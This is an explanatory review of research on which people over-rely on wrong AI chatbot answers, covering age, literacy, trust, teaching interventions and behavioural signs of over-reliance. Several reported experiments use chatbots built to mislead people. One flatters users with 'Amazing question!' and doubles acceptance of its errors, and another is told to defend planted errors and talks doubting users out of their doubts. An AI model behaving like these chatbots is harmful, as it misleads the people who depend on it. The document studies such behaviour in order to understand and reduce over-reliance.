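Older people who are unfamiliar with AI don't necessarily trust it, which may be why the stereotype of the vulnerable older user fails. Many older people know little about how chatbots go wrong. Only 20% of Americans aged 65 and over have heard a lot about chatbots, and in the 2025 poll 81% of people over 50 wanted to learn more about AI's risks. But people who know little about a new technology may avoid it or doubt what it produces. They would then accept few wrong answers and also reject many right ones.

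In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who were more familiar with chatbots did worse when the chatbot was wrong, while those with greater digital literacy did better. These findings suggest that older people's tendency to have less experience with chatbots might protect them, but that their often weaker digital skills might make them more likely to accept wrong answers.

AI use and AI literacy are hard to separate from age. In the study of 56 younger and 74 older adults, nearly all the younger adults had used a language model and nearly all the older adults had not, so comparing them by age was almost the same as comparing them by experience. Researchers would need to recruit older people who use AI every day and younger people who don't, give them all the same right and wrong answers, and see whether any age difference remained. None of the studies described here did this, so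 we can't tell from them whether age has an effect once AI use or AI literacy is held constant.

Older people's results could also depend on the kind of error. The younger adults in that study scored higher on every cognitive test except vocabulary, as is usual, because people tend to keep their verbal knowledge as they age. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, fluid intelligence helped people reject wrong answers to reasoning puzzles. Older people might therefore miss more errors in reasoning but catch more errors of fact, at least on subjects they have had decades to learn about. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

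### Teenagers and students

Research on teenagers and students describes in more detail how they respond to wrong answers, but gives almost no rates. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), school students wrote instructions for their own chatbots and then tested them. A second AI model graded the instructions for clarity, detail and coherence. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be wrong but still fluent, without telling the student.

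This guaranteed that the students would meet plausible errors, but those who wrote better instructions met fewer of them. Even a careful count of accepted errors would partly reflect how well each student wrote instructions, so it couldn't be used to compare age groups. The design might also teach students that a chatbot's errors are caused by its user's mistakes.

Many of the Chinese middle-school students studied in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) blamed incorrect answers on how they had asked the question and tried rewording it. After several bad answers, they tended to ask fewer questions of that kind but didn't come to distrust the chatbot more generally. Avoiding a subject on which a chatbot often fails is reasonable, but blaming oneself is riskier, because a teenager who gets a more convincing answer after rewording the question may take that as proof that it is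 correct.

In interviews for *From initial trust to critical reconstruction*, 16 of 21 upper secondary students said they initially trusted answers that sounded fluent and technical. One said that if an answer about unfamiliar physics used the right terms, "I'll just accept it". Students who felt surer of their science knowledge did this less. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) similarly found that students noticed invented references, which they could look up, but missed faulty reasoning in subjects they didn't know well.

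Both findings probably have more to do with knowledge than with youth. Students are studying subjects they haven't yet learned, and a 60-year-old new to physics might accept the same explanation. Neither study had an older group for comparison. Little evidence shows how often AI makes students' answers worse. *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (2026) found that chatbot output helped students with some multiple-choice tasks and hindered them with others, and called for a larger experiment to establish whether the effects were statistically reliable.

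### Numerate people give algorithms more weight

The best-known evidence on how numeracy affects reliance comes from the same experiment by Logg and colleagues. 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. The researchers told about half of them that an algorithm had calculated the estimate from the guesses of people in an earlier study, and told the rest it was those people's average guess. Everyone also took an 11-question numeracy test.

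On average, people moved 45% of the way to the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. More numerate people gave the algorithm's estimate more weight (a correlation of 0.21), but not the human one (−0.12, not significant). By a rough calculation, a difference that large between the two correlations would arise by chance about one time in 50. The link with the algorithm's estimate is still weak, since numeracy accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how far people moved toward it.

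Moving closer to the algorithm's estimate of 163 pounds made nearly everyone more accurate, because the man weighed 164. Numerate people's greater reliance on the estimate therefore isn't evidence that they over-rely on algorithms. If two people first guess 140, and one moves 45% of the way to the estimate while the other moves 65%, they end at about 150 and 155. The second person relied on the algorithm more and came closer to the truth. An average of hundreds of guesses is usually better than any single guess, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

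If the algorithm had wrongly given 120 pounds, the same habits would have led the first person to 131 and the second to 127, so the second, who relied on it more, would have done worse. Numerate people might have noticed that 120 was implausible and given it less weight, but Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same good estimate, so their experiment didn't test this.

It is also unclear whether numerate people relied on the algorithm for a good reason. If they had understood the value of averaging, they should have given extra weight to the human estimate too, since its description called it an average, but they didn't. They may just have felt more comfortable with anything that involved calculation, which in this case happened to lead them in the right direction.

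People in general gave the algorithm too little weight. In a follow-up, Logg and colleagues told 671 participants that the algorithm used the estimates of 314 people. Participants would have been most accurate if they had fully adopted its figure, but they moved only 34% of the way towards it. Logg and colleagues also compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public. The professionals gave all advice less weight, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

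That comparison did include one piece of bad advice. Participants forecast whether a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of 2016. The advice put the chance at 12%, and a government imposed such sanctions on December 29. Anyone who had given a higher figure would have been more accurate keeping it. But the accuracy results combine this question with two others on which the advice was better, and Logg and colleagues report no link with numeracy for any of them.

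### Wrong numbers

There is little direct evidence on whether less numerate people accept more wrong AI answers about risks, doses, statistics or money. None of the experiments described so far tested people's numeracy and then gave them such answers. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers to arithmetic puzzles, and people who struggle with numbers probably accepted more of them, but Shaw and Nave did not measure numeracy.

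Numeracy should help people catch errors in an AI's arithmetic, but not errors in the facts it starts from. Suppose an AI recommends 15 milligrams of a medicine per kilogram of body weight, then gives the dose for a 20-kilogram child as 3,000 milligrams. A parent who multiplies 15 by 20 gets 300 and can see that something is wrong without knowing any medicine. If the AI instead starts from a false figure of 50 milligrams per kilogram and correctly calculates 1,000, only someone who knows the drug or looks it up will catch the error.

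Numerate people could be better at spotting errors that arithmetic can expose but more likely than others to accept errors that it can't. Logg and colleagues' result suggests that they tend to give calculated answers more weight, which might make them readier to accept a wrong figure when nothing in the answer gives it away. An experiment that planted both kinds of error could test this, but one that planted only arithmetic slips would make numeracy look more protective than it is.

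### Health literacy

Health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information, is more relevant to questions about symptoms and medicines, but here too most of the evidence comes from people rating themselves. In the 2024 poll of over-50s, 20% had little or no confidence that they could spot health misinformation, according to the University of Michigan's *Most older adults don’t trust AI-generated health information*. The share was higher among people with poorer physical health, mental health or memory. The 20% wouldn't include people who overrate their ability to spot misinformation.

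The University of Michigan's *Older adults and AI* reports on the 2025 poll, which asked about AI specifically. People in fair or poor health were less confident than others that they could spot incorrect AI-generated information, and they also trusted AI-generated health information less. If they act on that distrust, their over-reliance rate could be low even if they are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. They would instead risk ignoring correct answers, such as a warning that two of their medicines shouldn't be taken together.

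## Do trust in AI, knowledge of AI and self-confidence predict over-reliance?

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, trust in AI predicted dependence on the chatbot better than either thinking trait did, and each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied a person's dependence by 2.81. But people who trust AI accept more of its right answers as well as more of its wrong ones, so trust can raise or lower their scores. Knowledge of AI should be more useful if it helps people work out which answers to doubt. Self-confidence could lead people to keep their own answers whether the AI is right or wrong.

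### When people can look the answer up

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, though many websites name Asian elephants. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three, and its wrong answers were common mistakes from search results. Participants could search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

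After each question, participants rated their familiarity with its topic, their confidence in their answer and how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. At the end, they rated their trust in chatbots, using statements such as "AI chatbots are reliable". They also rated their chatbot literacy, meaning how well they knew seven terms such as "token" and "hallucination". The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure on the log-odds of each outcome. Zero means no effect, an effect of 0.54 multiplies the odds by 1.7, and an effect of −0.37 multiplies them by 0.7.

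| Measure | Correct when the chatbot was right | Correct when it was wrong | Accepted its wrong answer | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 0.54 | −0.37 | 0.71 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Chatbot literacy | −0.15 (not significant) | 0.41 | −0.15 (not significant) | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Felt familiarity with the topic | 0.35 | −0.45 | 0.42 | −0.09 (not significant) |
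| Confidence in own answer | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.38 | −0.29 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | −1.55 | 0.91 | −1.87 | −0.17 |

People who trusted chatbots more accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, with no sign that they were better at telling them apart. The two effects cancelled out overall because the chatbot was right half the time. For a typical participant, the estimates imply that one standard deviation more trust raised accuracy from 75% to 84% when the chatbot was right and lowered it from 15% to 11% when it was wrong. If the chatbot had been right nine times out of ten, the same estimates imply that the more trusting person would have been more accurate by about seven percentage points.

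Most participants either opened at least one non-AI website on every one of the six questions (82 people) or never opened one (63 people). People who trusted chatbots were much less likely to open such sites and more likely to ask the chatbot further questions, which is a weak way to catch its mistakes. Still, people who visited more non-AI sites were no more accurate. The researchers had picked questions on which online sources conflict, so a search could easily turn up the same error.

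The chatbot's manner mattered about as much as trust did. Some participants got a version that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, and their odds of accepting a wrong answer were about twice as high. Very few mentioned its warmth when they explained how they had decided. (Most people who started the survey gave up when they learned about the browser extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.)

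### Does knowing about AI help people catch its errors?

Chatbot literacy did not clearly help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. It raised accuracy when the chatbot was wrong and had no significant effect on accuracy when the chatbot was right, but literate participants accepted nearly as many wrong answers as everyone else. The estimated effect of literacy on acceptance was −0.15 for both right and wrong answers, and neither estimate was significant.

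These results are compatible because each question had four options, and literate participants who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer may have been better at finding the right one among the other three. Literate participants didn't check more often, so Yazan and colleagues suggest that they judged what they read more critically. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that literacy helps people find the right answer when a chatbot is wrong than that it reduces over-reliance.

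Asking people to rate their knowledge of seven terms is also a crude test of AI literacy. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 Taiwanese teachers a 25-question test on AI and asked them to rate their own competence on 15 statements. The two scores were only weakly correlated, and the sample included distinct groups who overrated and underrated themselves. A self-rated literacy scale may therefore measure how comfortable people feel with AI as much as what they know about it.

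A larger experiment found no direct benefit from self-rated AI literacy. Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026), in *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, asked 432 computing students in Florida to predict the output of 14 short pieces of Python code. An AI assistant gave a recommendation with reasons for each, but six of the recommendations were deliberately misleading. Students accepted 86% of the misleading recommendations and rejected only 2% of the correct ones. Those averages imply a d′ of about 0.9, so the students had some ability to tell misleading recommendations from correct ones, but their tendency to accept was so strong that they rarely rejected the misleading ones.

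Pitts and colleagues scored each student on "appropriate reliance", the share of the 14 decisions in which the student accepted a correct recommendation or rejected a misleading one. The average was 62%, only five percentage points above what a student would have scored by accepting every recommendation. Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter definition, under which people must recognise whether advice is correct and act on that judgement, so simply going along with a mostly accurate system doesn't qualify.

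Students who trusted the assistant more scored lower, with a correlation of −0.42. Each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale went with a drop of 3.65 percentage points. The benefits and harms of trust didn't cancel out as they did in the web-search experiment, because these students already accepted almost every correct recommendation, so more trust could hardly improve their scores. AI literacy, need for cognition, confidence in programming and self-rated programming knowledge had almost no correlation with appropriate reliance (all between −0.04 and 0.04).

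The relationship between trust and appropriate reliance depended on students' AI literacy and need for cognition. Among students whose trust was one standard deviation below average, each additional standard deviation of AI literacy was associated with about two percentage points more appropriate reliance. Among students whose trust was one standard deviation above average, AI literacy made no difference. Need for cognition showed a similar pattern. Pitts and colleagues suggest that even reflective or knowledgeable students may stop checking a system once they trust it.

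This is plausible, but two percentage points is only about a quarter of one problem out of 14. The students also rated their trust after the task, so those who knew more about AI's weaknesses, or who enjoyed thinking, may have lowered their trust more sharply after catching an error. Their trust ratings would then match their decisions more closely, producing the same statistical result even if trust had never stopped anyone from checking.

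### People who know less about AI are often keener to use it

Seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) mostly found that people who know less about AI want to use it more. The six studies that looked at individuals used tests to measure their knowledge. In four polls in the same paper, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more.

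In one of these studies, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI, then rated how much of four writing assignments they would give to a chatbot, from 1 (none) to 5 (all of it, submitted unchanged). Students who got ten more questions right scored about half a point lower on this scale. In another study, people with lower test scores reported using AI more often over the previous six months. The link was modest. By a rough calculation from four of the studies, AI literacy accounted for 0.5% to 10% of the differences between people.

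Tully and colleagues attribute the link to AI seeming magical. People who don't know how a language model produces a joke or a love poem may be more impressed that it can. In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower AI literacy were slightly more interested in using AI, even though they rated it as less capable and feared its effects more.

The link also depends on the task. In the last study, less literate people were keener on AI for tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as emotion or a sense of humour, while more literate people were keener on it for tasks that don't, such as those needing only logic or calculation. Careless answers could explain some of this. People who click at random get low test scores and middling preferences, so they would seem unusually keen on AI where most people prefer a human and unusually reluctant where most prefer AI. But the result of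 the student study was still significant after the researchers excluded the many students who had failed an attention check.

None of these studies tested whether people accept wrong answers. They are relevant to how many AI answers people see and on what subjects. People who know little about AI may ask it more about feelings and relationships, where it is hard to judge whether an answer is right. Those who know more may use it more for calculations.

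### Confidence in oneself and confidence in the result

He and colleagues found that people who overrate their own ability tend to under-rely on AI. In the web-search experiment, however, participants who were more confident in their individual answers had accepted fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers and about as many of its right ones. No other measure in the table separated right answers from wrong ones in this way. But participants rated their confidence after they had answered and done any searching. Someone who had just found a reliable page about dolphins would naturally feel sure, so confidence may have been a result of catching the error.

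Feeling familiar with the topic made people more likely to accept wrong answers. Average familiarity was only about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7 for each question, so this mostly compares people who felt they knew nothing with people who felt they knew a little. A little knowledge could easily mislead people on these questions. For example, someone who vaguely remembers that elephants recognise themselves in mirrors will find the chatbot's wrong answer more convincing than someone who has never heard of the experiment.

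People also overestimate how well they do with an AI's help. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, in which AI users overestimated their scores by about four points. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, users with higher AI literacy overestimated themselves more than novices did.

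Overestimating your score is different from accepting wrong answers, but people who think they have the right answer have little reason to check it or to admit that they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with an AI that was usually wrong, in which people admitted ignorance in 44% of responses without AI and 3% with it. AI literacy might therefore help people find better answers while leaving them too sure of those answers.

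### Asking AI to decide personal questions

Trust and other attitudes may matter more when a question has no correct answer to check against. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim et al., 2026) studied requests that ask an AI to make a personal judgement or decision for the user, such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" Asking which factors might make the criticism fair or unfair doesn't count, because it leaves the judgement to the user. Researchers can't count wrong answers to these requests, so the requests measure only how much people hand over to AI.

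In the main experiment, 520 people discussed a real, unresolved decision about work or relationships. Some knew they were talking to an AI. Others believed they were talking to another participant, who was actually an AI playing a human. People who knew they were talking to an AI asked it to judge or decide in 20% of their messages, compared with 11% in the other group. About 65% did so at least once, compared with 51%. The difference may not come entirely from people's beliefs about AI, because the AI playing a human probably wrote different replies, which could have prompted different questions.

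Before the conversation, participants in the AI group also described AI with a metaphor, and the researchers used a language model to rate how warm and how positive each metaphor was. Each standard deviation of warmth multiplied the odds of making at least one such request by 1.55, and each standard deviation of positivity by 1.34. For an average participant, one standard deviation more warmth would mean a rise in probability from about 65% to 75%. Because the metaphors came first, the conversation can't have shaped them, which is an advantage over trust ratings that people give after a task. But past experience might explain both the metaphors and the requests, if people who have had good advice from AI see it as warmer and ask it for more.

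The AI's behaviour mattered too. Cheng and colleagues analysed three weeks of conversations between 1,015 people and chatbots that affirmed their views, challenged them or did neither. Requests for a judgement or decision made up about 5.5% of messages to the affirming and challenging chatbots, compared with 4.4% of messages to the chatbot that did neither. So an AI that takes sides, even against the user, may encourage people to ask it for judgements or decisions.

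Many people don't realise how often they ask AI to judge or decide for them. Another 52 people ranked the ways they used AI and then shared an analysis of their chat histories. Only 12 had correctly named their most common type of personal request, and as a group they underestimated how often they asked for judgements or decisions. After seeing the results, 19 said they wanted to do this less. People may also underestimate how often they use AI for ordinary tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use it for 33% of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. Questionnaires about AI habits are therefore a poor substitute for records of actual use.

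### Does trust explain over-reliance or restate it?

Agreeing that "I can trust AI chatbots" is very close to saying "I accept what chatbots tell me". If people who agree with the first statement also accept more of a chatbot's answers in an experiment, including its wrong ones, the result shows that people can describe their own behaviour, but not why they behave that way. A correlation between over-reliance and need for cognition (how much someone enjoys hard thinking) would be more informative, because statements about enjoying hard thinking don't mention AI.

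Shaw and Nave, Yazan and colleagues, and Pitts and colleagues all measured trust after the task. This makes the problem worse, because part of the correlation could come from people trusting the AI less after catching its errors. The same applies to chatbot literacy in the web-search experiment, though probably less, since seeing a few wrong answers is unlikely to change whether someone knows what a "token" is.

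One experiment suggests that people can doubt AI in general and still believe the answer in front of them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the experiment, in which an intervention that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims AI had generated. If trust caused over-reliance, more scepticism should have reduced that influence. However, the change in scepticism may have been too small, and one experiment can't rule out a causal effect.

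Trust also leaves much of the variation between people unexplained. In the web-search experiment, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust doubled the odds of accepting a wrong answer. People also differed in ways that neither trust nor the other measured factors explained, and one standard deviation of that remaining variation multiplied the odds by about four.

It seems safest to treat trust as a description of how readily a person accepts AI answers, and only possibly as a cause. The description can still be useful, for example in safeguards that respond to trust, which only need it to track what people accept. To find out whether trust is a cause, researchers would have to measure it well before the task, raise or lower it at random, and count the right and wrong answers people then accept. None of the experiments described here did all of this.

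### What teaching can change

Knowing more about AI doesn't always reduce over-reliance on it. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested this with final-year high school students, randomly assigning some to read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They accepted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text didn't significantly reduce that rate. Students who had read it also ignored more of the correct recommendations, according to the University of Warwick's summary of the paper, so the text seems to have made them warier without making them better at spotting errors.

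A longer and more practical lesson had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged about 13 to 15. The pupils learned why chatbots make mistakes, then practised judging a chatbot's answers and rewriting their prompts. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot and a suggested prompt for each. Half of the suggested prompts left out important information and so tended to produce poor answers.

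Pupils who had attended the workshop used 52% of the incomplete prompts unchanged, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. After using one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at recognising when an answer was likely to be poor, and their final scores were modestly higher. They used slightly fewer of the good prompts too, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

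These results are encouraging, but a randomised trial would have given stronger evidence. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the workshop group may have been keener or more able to begin with. The researchers also didn't measure how often pupils accepted wrong answers, so the workshop may have improved how they questioned the chatbot without reducing over-reliance. We also don't know whether the habits lasted longer than two days.

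Questionnaires would have been a poor way to find the pupils who needed the workshop. The pupils' views of AI, including how reliable they thought it was, did not reliably predict what they did or how well they scored, and neither did their ratings of how well they monitored their own thinking.

Practice may explain why the workshop did better than the text, but what people learn probably matters too. Blanchard and colleagues report that a standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI tended to fail did help people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately, in three different kinds of task. People can't use a general warning to decide which answers to check, but if they know that a system often invents references and rarely gets arithmetic wrong, they can check the references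 and accept the arithmetic.

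## Is over-reliance a lasting trait, and can it be detected in advance?

Over-reliance would be a lasting trait if the people who accept the most wrong AI answers today were mostly the same people who accept the most next month, on other subjects and with other AI systems. Researchers have linked over-reliance to trust, thinking style and knowledge, but nearly always by comparing people in a single sitting. Those comparisons can't rule out that the situation matters more than the person, and that almost anyone will accept a confidently worded wrong answer they can't easily check.

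### When nearly everyone follows the AI

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer. Some people worked alone and others had advice from an AI. The researchers chose details that few websites mention, and the language model they used almost always answered wrong.

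In the first experiment, people without the AI said "I don't know" to 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a repeat with stored AI answers, the rate fell from 44% to 3%, as The Next Web reported. The other three experiments also varied the stakes. Some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does above search results. Each cell in the table gives the figure without AI, then with it. The percentage of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two columns.

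| Experiment | Said "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payment | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 55% → 89% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 46% → 81% |
| Study 3, no payment | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | 40% → 87% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | 32% → 76% |
| Study 4, no payment | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | 38% → 92% |
| Study 4, payment | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | 34% → 79% |

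The AI raised the share of wrong answers by 34 to 54 percentage points. Some of these replaced an "I don't know", but correct answers also fell, from 27.5% to 9.2% across the unpaid groups, so some people must have given up correct answers that they knew or would have guessed. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, unpaid participants with the AI were also much more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 for those working alone.

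Payment helped, but much less than the AI hurt. It lowered the share of wrong answers among people with the AI by 8 to 13 points, and where they could choose whether to consult it, they did so slightly less often. Under the payment rule in Study 3, the average person with the AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone working alone. (Incentives did more in Shaw and Nave's experiments, where they came with immediate feedback.)

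Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Asking an AI about a film is reasonable, and several newer models the researchers tried often answered five of the six questions correctly. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the AI is usually right. The experiments are weaker evidence of carelessness than of what people do when they can't tell that an AI is likely to be wrong.

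When the AI's answer appeared automatically and nothing was at stake, 92% of users' answers were wrong. If nearly everyone makes nearly every mistake, there are few differences between people for a trait to predict, and a questionnaire that identified the most susceptible users would miss most of the problem.

Changing the setting, for instance by giving people feedback, can also protect them from over-relying on AI. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants answered 30 hard questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. In the early conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer with some people and the wrong answer with others. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation went on to follow the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. People who got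 no feedback followed the reliable one 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, so they apparently hadn't learned which kind they had.

Traits still mattered in those experiments, where people who scored high on need for cognition resisted persuasion best. But participants filled in the need-for-cognition questionnaire after the conversations, and people who resist persuasion may resist good advice too.

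### Stable for twenty minutes

The most direct evidence that some people over-rely more consistently than others comes from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024). Participants played doctors prescribing medicines to sick aliens, and could find the best medicine for each alien by applying a set of rules to its symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers counted an answer as over-reliance if it matched a wrong or inferior recommendation from the AI.

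The first experiment had 159 participants and the second had 316. Each lasted 20 minutes, and some participants in each had no AI. The researchers used the first ten minutes to split the rest into an over-relying half and a less reliant half. In both experiments, the split held for the last ten minutes, well beyond chance. The published statistics imply that about 71% of people stayed in the same group in the first experiment, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In the second, it was about 69% of those without time pressure and 67% of those with it. About three in ten people therefore changed groups within a single session.

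Personality questionnaires did much worse. Before the second experiment, participants answered questionnaires on need for cognition, the "Big Five" personality traits and how well they perform under time pressure. None significantly predicted who would over-rely. The closest to significance was people's own rating of how they cope with time pressure (p = 0.051, among those who were under it). Neuroticism (p = 0.07) and need for cognition (p = 0.10) came next, both among those who weren't under time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues label the figures reported with these p-values as correlations, but a correlation of −0.31 in nearly 140 people would be highly significant, so they are probably regression coefficients and don't show how strong the links were. The questionnaires were also very short, with only four questions on need for cognition, which makes any real link harder to find.

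Swaroop and colleagues take the consistency as evidence of an underlying trait, which it may be, but several temporary causes would produce the same result. A person who is tired or in a hurry will probably stay that way for 20 minutes, and the over-reliers did answer faster. Differences in skill could also be mistaken for a trait, because the researchers measured agreement with the AI's errors, which tends to be higher among people who are bad at the puzzles. Participants also got no feedback after the practice questions, so they had little reason to change their approach. In the experiments with the persuasive chatbot, feedback cut the unreliable version's success by more than half.

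Changing circumstances may disrupt the pattern as well. The first experiment alternated five-minute shifts with and without a timer. Over-reliance in the first shift predicted over-reliance in the other three when the first shift was timed, but not when it was untimed. Swaroop and colleagues read this as a sign that people change how they work once they have felt time pressure. They may be right, but the difference between the two results could easily be due to chance. Only 41 people started with an untimed shift, and most of them would have finished just five or six puzzles in it. Because the AI's first two recommendations were always right, they had probably seen only one to three faulty ones.

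The second experiment gives firmer evidence that time pressure matters. When the AI's recommendation was on the screen from the start, a timer raised average over-reliance from 41% to 59%. Someone a hospital classed as safe during a quiet shift might therefore over-rely on the AI when rushed.

### Other days, other tasks

A fairer test of whether over-reliance is a lasting trait would measure it in the same people weeks apart and on different tasks. Very little research does either. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most studies of AI-assisted decisions take place in single sessions, and Raees and Papangelis list change over time among the less explored questions.

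The study closest to a retest of reliance on AI used a human adviser. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) had 39 people in Switzerland bet on a lottery 153 times, then do it again two weeks later. Before each bet, participants saw the true odds and a video of an adviser recommending one of two colours. The adviser was helpful for a long stretch, then switched unpredictably between helpful and misleading.

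Karvelis and colleagues measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone gets the same score both times and about 0 if a person's two scores are no more alike than two strangers' scores. The correlation for how often people took the advice was below 0.5, which counts as poor. Overall accuracy was more stable, at 0.61. The researchers attribute part of the instability to measurement noise and a little to practice, and suggest that people's temporary states may account for much of the rest.

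This is only a warning about AI advice. The sample was small and the participants were mostly around 30, and it is hard to rank such similar people consistently. An adviser who may be lying also poses a different problem from a chatbot that makes mistakes.

Noisy measurement can also hide a real trait. Suppose the true correlation between a trait and over-reliance is 0.5, and the reliability is 0.8 for the trait questionnaire and 0.45 for a short over-reliance task. The expected observed correlation would then be only 0.3 (0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.45)). So the weak results for traits in short experiments may understate how well those traits predict a person's over-reliance over a year.

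Studies that follow chatbot users over time have mostly looked at averages. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as more competent and more useful with each session, whichever version they used. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and reports a shift towards relying on AI. A rising average is compatible with a stable trait, because if everyone's reliance rises together, the same people remain the heaviest over-reliers. It would still make screening harder, since a cut-off might be out of date within months.

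Some evidence suggests that over-reliance develops during the interaction. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) measured programming students' need for cognition, AI literacy, confidence in programming and general trust in AI before the task, and none correlated significantly with over-reliance. Trust in the chatbot after the task did, with a correlation of 0.44. But the reported p-values imply only about 50 students, too few for a correlation below about 0.28 to reach significance, so the study can't rule out the modest trait effects that larger ones have found. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), where people worked through 30 problems with an AI, also links over-reliance to the trust they had most recently reported. That is consistent with over-reliance changing from one problem to the next, though some people may simply have reported high trust throughout.

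People's opinions of an AI don't always change much during a session, even with feedback. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI answers on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each answer they learned whether the AI had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases the estimate didn't change. Biswas and colleagues point out that some of those people may have changed their minds too little to bother moving a slider. But if many really do ignore most of the feedback, that would keep their reliance steady for half an hour even without a deeper trait.

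That experiment gave every participant all three kinds of task, so its data could show whether someone who over-relies on AI for grammar also over-relies on it for travel plans. The reanalysis was about beliefs and didn't cover this question. Until it is answered, there is no good reason to assume that a person who accepts bad code from a chatbot will also accept bad medical advice.

### Signs in the way people work

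Software might identify users who over-rely on AI by recording what they do. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) logged the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting of 77 people who used a chatbot with planted errors. The participants ranked survival equipment for the moon or a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. For the summary and the trip, the study measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that ended up in the person's work. For the rankings, it measured how much worse the person did with the chatbot than without it.

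The researchers cut the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used a neural network to group similar windows, and looked for groups that came mostly from people with high or low over-reliance. They describe five patterns:

| Pattern | Task | High over-reliance | Low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits |
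| Reading the task first | Summary, trip | Pattern absent | Scrolled through the instructions before anything else |
| Going back to the chatbot | Rankings | Looked again for each item ranked | Read the answer, then ranked the items alone |
| Editing | Summary | Fast scrolling, then one long paste | Small changes to particular words |
| Hesitating | Rankings | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then gave in | Pattern absent |

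Most of these are signs that over-reliance is already happening. Someone who pastes a whole summary without editing it keeps its errors, so the log and the score partly record the same act. Reading the task first comes closest to an early warning, since it often happened within about 20 seconds of starting.

Users can ask follow-up questions and still over-rely on AI. Ibrahim and colleagues suggested recording such questions as a sign of how people rely on AI. The nine people who showed the hesitation pattern had doubts and asked about them, but the chatbot had instructions to defend its errors, and it persuaded them. A system that counted their questions as checking would have wrongly classed them as safe.

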